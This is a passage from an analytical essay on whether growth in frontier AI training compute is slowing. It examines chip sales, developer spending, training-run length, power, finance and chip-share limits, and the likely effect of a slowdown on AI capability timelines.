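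Total investment is a poor guide to how much compute is available now. As Axios points out, some of the money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, noted that four companies' forecast spending of $600 billion for 2026 would rent almost 50 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year. The companies won't add nearly that much in 2026, so part of the spending must be for later years. Growth in usable compute could therefore slow while investment is still rising, or continue for a year or more after companies cut their budgets.

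Spending by AI developers is a more direct check. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These two figures imply average growth of about 4.3x a year, but they don't show whether growth slowed, because 6x a year in the first half of the period and 3x in the second would give about the same average.

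More spending doesn't always buy proportionally more compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that short-term rental prices for compute had risen over 40% from a low in February. If the unit price of all a company's compute rose 40% in a year, 4x the spending would buy only about 2.9x the compute. Long-term contracts protect developers from some of these price increases.

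The share of compute spending that goes to serving users can also change. Dwarkesh Podcast cites an estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to inference, and offers a guess that the share is now around half or more. If the share rose from 25% to 50% in two years while total compute spending grew 3x a year, spending on training and experiments would have grown only 2.4x a year.

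### Which series have slowed

| Series | Data points | Growth per year | Has growth slowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's compute revenue | Three fiscal years and nine months | 3.4x, then 2.6x, then less | Yes |
| Chip sales per quarter | 14 quarters, without the incomplete ones, in the January edition | About 6x in 2023, 2.5x since 2024 | Yes, and perhaps further in 2026 |
| Largest data centre by compute | 9 records | 3.3x | Possibly, but there are too few records |
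| Largest data centre by power | Records since mid-2024 | 2.3x | Too short to tell |
| Cloud companies' investment | First and last values | About 1.6x to 1.7x | No sign of it, but two values can't rule it out |
| Anthropic's compute spending | First and last values | 4x | Two values can't show it |
| OpenAI's data centre power | Three year-ends, 2023 to 2025 | 3x in both years | Not by 2025 |

The slowdown in chip sales is better established than any recent change in training compute, but training compute need not have slowed at the same time. For the largest training run to keep growing 5x a year while the chip stock grows 2.6x, the share of chips used for the run, its length and the speed achieved per chip must together grow 1.9x a year. Leading developers could manage this for a time by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30%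 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's Josh You. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's own computing power grew around 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the share of OpenAI's chips used for its largest run, the run's length and the speed per chip would together have to grow only 1.25x a year.

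## Causes that could slow growth, and when they would bind

A training run's compute depends on how many chips the developer uses, how long it runs them and how fast each chip works. Some of these factors have limits that we can estimate. We can then work out how much growth would slow, and roughly when, before there are enough new models to measure the slowdown.

### The three factors

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using models since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest at release.

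| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale. The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x trend in recorded compute, because data on at least one factor is missing for many models.

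The number of chips has a larger share among the very largest models, at 48% for the top five, but the differences between the top 5, 10 and 15 are not statistically significant. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in speed per chip to 1.6x a year. If rising utilisation counted as a fourth factor, its share would be about 7% (90% interval 0% to 12%).

A single factor can also be less noisy than the total. In a separate analysis of 38 language models, Epoch AI found that training time among the top five had grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. That interval implies a scatter of about 0.17 OOM, compared with 0.3 OOM in the earlier compute examples.

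If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6x a year. With six independent models a year and five years of earlier data, detecting this with 80% power would take about five years using the compute series, but only about two and a half using the training-time series. The second test is still slow, and it requires developers to keep disclosing training times. Estimating how long training runs can get before they must stop growing could give a much earlier warning.

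### How long a training run can get

Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a fixed date. It can start now and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. If L is the length of the run in years and g is the rate at which chips and methods improve, then

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

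The first term rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls because the developer must start with older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs, assuming that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1 / 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). If training runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, they would reach that length in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029).

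The limit depends on what the developer gains by waiting. With the 2022 inputs, it was 3.6 years if only chips improved, 1.2 years if algorithms improved too, and 6.5 months if the budget also grew. A developer that can add new chips during a run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for this case, and it gave a limit of 10.2 months. With the newer inputs and training budgets growing 2.4x a year, the same formula gives about 6.9 months. On trend, training runs would reach that length in autumn 2026.

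None of these lengths is a hard limit, because the curve is flat near its peak. With g = 1.40, a three-month run reaches 67% of the maximum effective compute and a six-month run reaches 94%, so extending the run from six months to the optimal 8.6 adds only the remaining 6%. Growth in training time might therefore fade gradually instead of stopping on a particular date.

Once it ends, a developer could keep compute growing 5x a year by adding chips faster. Given the rate in the table, chips per run would have to grow about 2.4x a year instead of 1.7x.

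*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the argument on 95 training runs. The longest took six months, which ruled out only the strictest version of the limit. But the average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old, so developers were evidently not timing their runs to get the best hardware. Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the downside of releasing late, but he still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

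Training time may already have stopped growing for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, mentions reports that frontier training runs have stabilised at around two months. If they had followed the 1.4x trend, they would have lasted more than four months by mid-2025. If the reports are right, one of the three sources of compute growth is already gone, but developers could still make runs about four times longer before reaching the economic limit.

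### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in a developer's total compute would slow because larger projects take longer to complete. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They pay for one expansion and wait to see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so growth slows if each expansion takes longer than the last.

| Investment in compute | Main task | Time from plan to use |
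|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, lead times rise by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that total was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035, which would lower average growth to 1.5x a year.

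The size of the effect is uncertain. The same article also mentions an increase of eight months per tenfold step and calls four months plausible. Epoch AI thought developers could keep training runs growing 5x a year for another one or two years by devoting a larger share of their chips to training.

So far, developers have built faster than the table suggests. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. OpenAI's spending growth has also risen. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This evidence counts against an early slowdown, but the longest delays in the table apply to projects larger than any developer has attempted.

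### The share of the world's chips

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply only until the developer uses most of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If the world total instead grew 2.6x a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach 80% in just over three years, in early 2029.

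After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total. For it to keep growing 4x a year, the world's spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

The limit comes sooner if other developers also expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the world total if 16 million were operating, or 51% if buyers installed chips more slowly and only 12 million were.

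A single training run has more room to grow. Epoch AI estimated in *AI in 2030* that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed computing capacity while it was under way. If runs stayed the same length, their compute grew 5x a year, and world capacity grew 2.6x a year, one run would need 20% of that capacity after about three years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used that large a share for all purposes in 2025.

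Companies can also get compute from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this let the leading developer keep increasing its compute when world supply doesn't keep up, but they leave less for other developers.

### Power

The electrical power needed for the largest training runs has doubled every year, according to Epoch AI. It has grown more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. If runs stopped getting longer, power would have to grow about 2.8x a year to keep compute on the same trend, so reaching the training-time limit would make the power limit bind sooner.

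Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Longterm Wiki. OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. It found that power would probably be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. If compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029. By the end of 2030 it would reach 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, where communication delays between chips might start to prevent larger runs.

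Developers can ease the power constraint by spreading a training run across several sites, so that no single place has to supply all the power. Total electricity supply is a smaller obstacle than connecting several gigawatts to the right sites quickly enough. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use only about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030.

### Finance

The largest AI developers are planning projects that cost far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's case. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Investors have since lent $34.5 billion for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

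A separate company borrows money to buy the chip systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments help repay the lenders, who have a claim on the hardware if the payments stop. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Google provides similar support for the rent on the data centres.

Investors charge 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Part of the difference is because lenders holding the supported debt also get repaid first.

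Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This seems right for 2026, especially since investors agreed to much of the lending before Anthropic's revenue surged. But over 90% of the debt had some support from Broadcom or Google, so this lending is weak evidence of how much investors would lend on Anthropic's credit alone.

Broadcom and its financing partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of similar projects through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the computing systems alone could cost up to about $690 billion. The cloud companies also have less cash to spare. Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend more on borrowing and savings.

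### Can growth continue to 2030?

Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that training compute is likely to keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030. It finds no clear obstacle in power, chips or data, partly because synthetic text and images could supplement the limited stock of human-written text. Investment is the largest uncertainty, but existing plans for new clusters support growth until 2028, and developers' revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if it kept growing at its recent pace.

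However, this forecast is consistent with a slowdown. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP, only 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. Reaching that level by the start of 2030 would take growth of 3.2x a year from July 2025. Grok 4 was probably well above the long-run trend line that the forecast extends, so compute could return to that line by growing more slowly for several years.

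*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, predicting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that would reduce growth from 5x a year to between 1.5x and 1.7x. Growth would be about that slow if training budgets nearly stopped rising, because better price-performance multiplies the compute a fixed budget can buy by only 1.35x a year. The disagreement depends largely on whether companies can keep multiplying their spending after 2028.

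### What would confirm each cause

These arguments are reasons to expect slower growth, but they aren't evidence that it has begun. The next table lists observations that would show a limit had started to bind.

| Cause | Possible date | What we would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2025 to 2029 | Run lengths stay level across several generations of models |
| Lead times | From 2026 or 2027 for training runs | Larger sites take longer to build, and developers wait longer between expansions |
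| Share of chips | About 2029 | The leading developers' share stops rising, and their compute grows only as fast as the world total |
| Power | About 2029 if runs grow 5x a year | Delivered chips wait longer for a power connection |
| Finance | No clear date | Lenders demand higher rates or reject projects that have chips and power available |

Chip rental prices help to show whether supply or finance is limiting growth. Prices rise when developers want more chips than suppliers can provide, and fall when developers run out of money and demand weakens. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen about 30% that year, which suggests that supply was a tighter limit than finance.

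There was also little sign that power was delaying installation at CoreWeave, a large cloud company. CoreWeave took about three months to bring delivered hardware into use in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

Even a confirmed limit on one factor would not necessarily slow the growth of total training compute. If training runs stopped getting longer but developers added chips faster, compute could keep growing at its old rate. To establish a slowdown, we would need to see that the other factors had not made up the difference.

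### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

In their November 2025 study, Whitfill and colleagues base the delay to AI capabilities on an assumed slowdown in compute growth, not one found in compute data. They took OpenAI's projected spending on compute up to 2030 from a report in The Information, a technology news outlet. They converted dollars into FLOP by assuming that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Compute growth slows from about 2028 in this projection, and they assume that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after 2030.

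In their model, more compute lengthens time horizons both directly and through better algorithms. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then in OOM per year

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. For research, λ measures the benefit of more experiments, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, compute growth of 5x a year would double time horizons about every six months, close to the seven-month doubling time measured for 2019–2025.

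The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the progress they require takes place after the slowdown. If the doubling time rose from seven months to 14, a capability four doublings away would arrive 2.3 years late, and one eight doublings away would arrive 4.7 years late. For the same reason, the study's forecast delay for month-long tasks is longer at 80% reliability (seven years) than at 50% (four years).

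Whitfill and colleagues also tried other assumptions. When they included the work of human researchers, halving compute growth reduced growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let the benefit of extra compute shrink as models grew, the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

The proportional relationship now looks less certain than it did in 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, more than twice as fast as the rate behind the forecast. Growth in training compute shows no sign of having sped up to match. Reasoning methods or other improvements may therefore have raised capabilities without a proportional increase in compute, in which case the forecast dates are probably too late. A compute slowdown could still delay progress, but the 2019–2025 relationship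 may not predict by how much.
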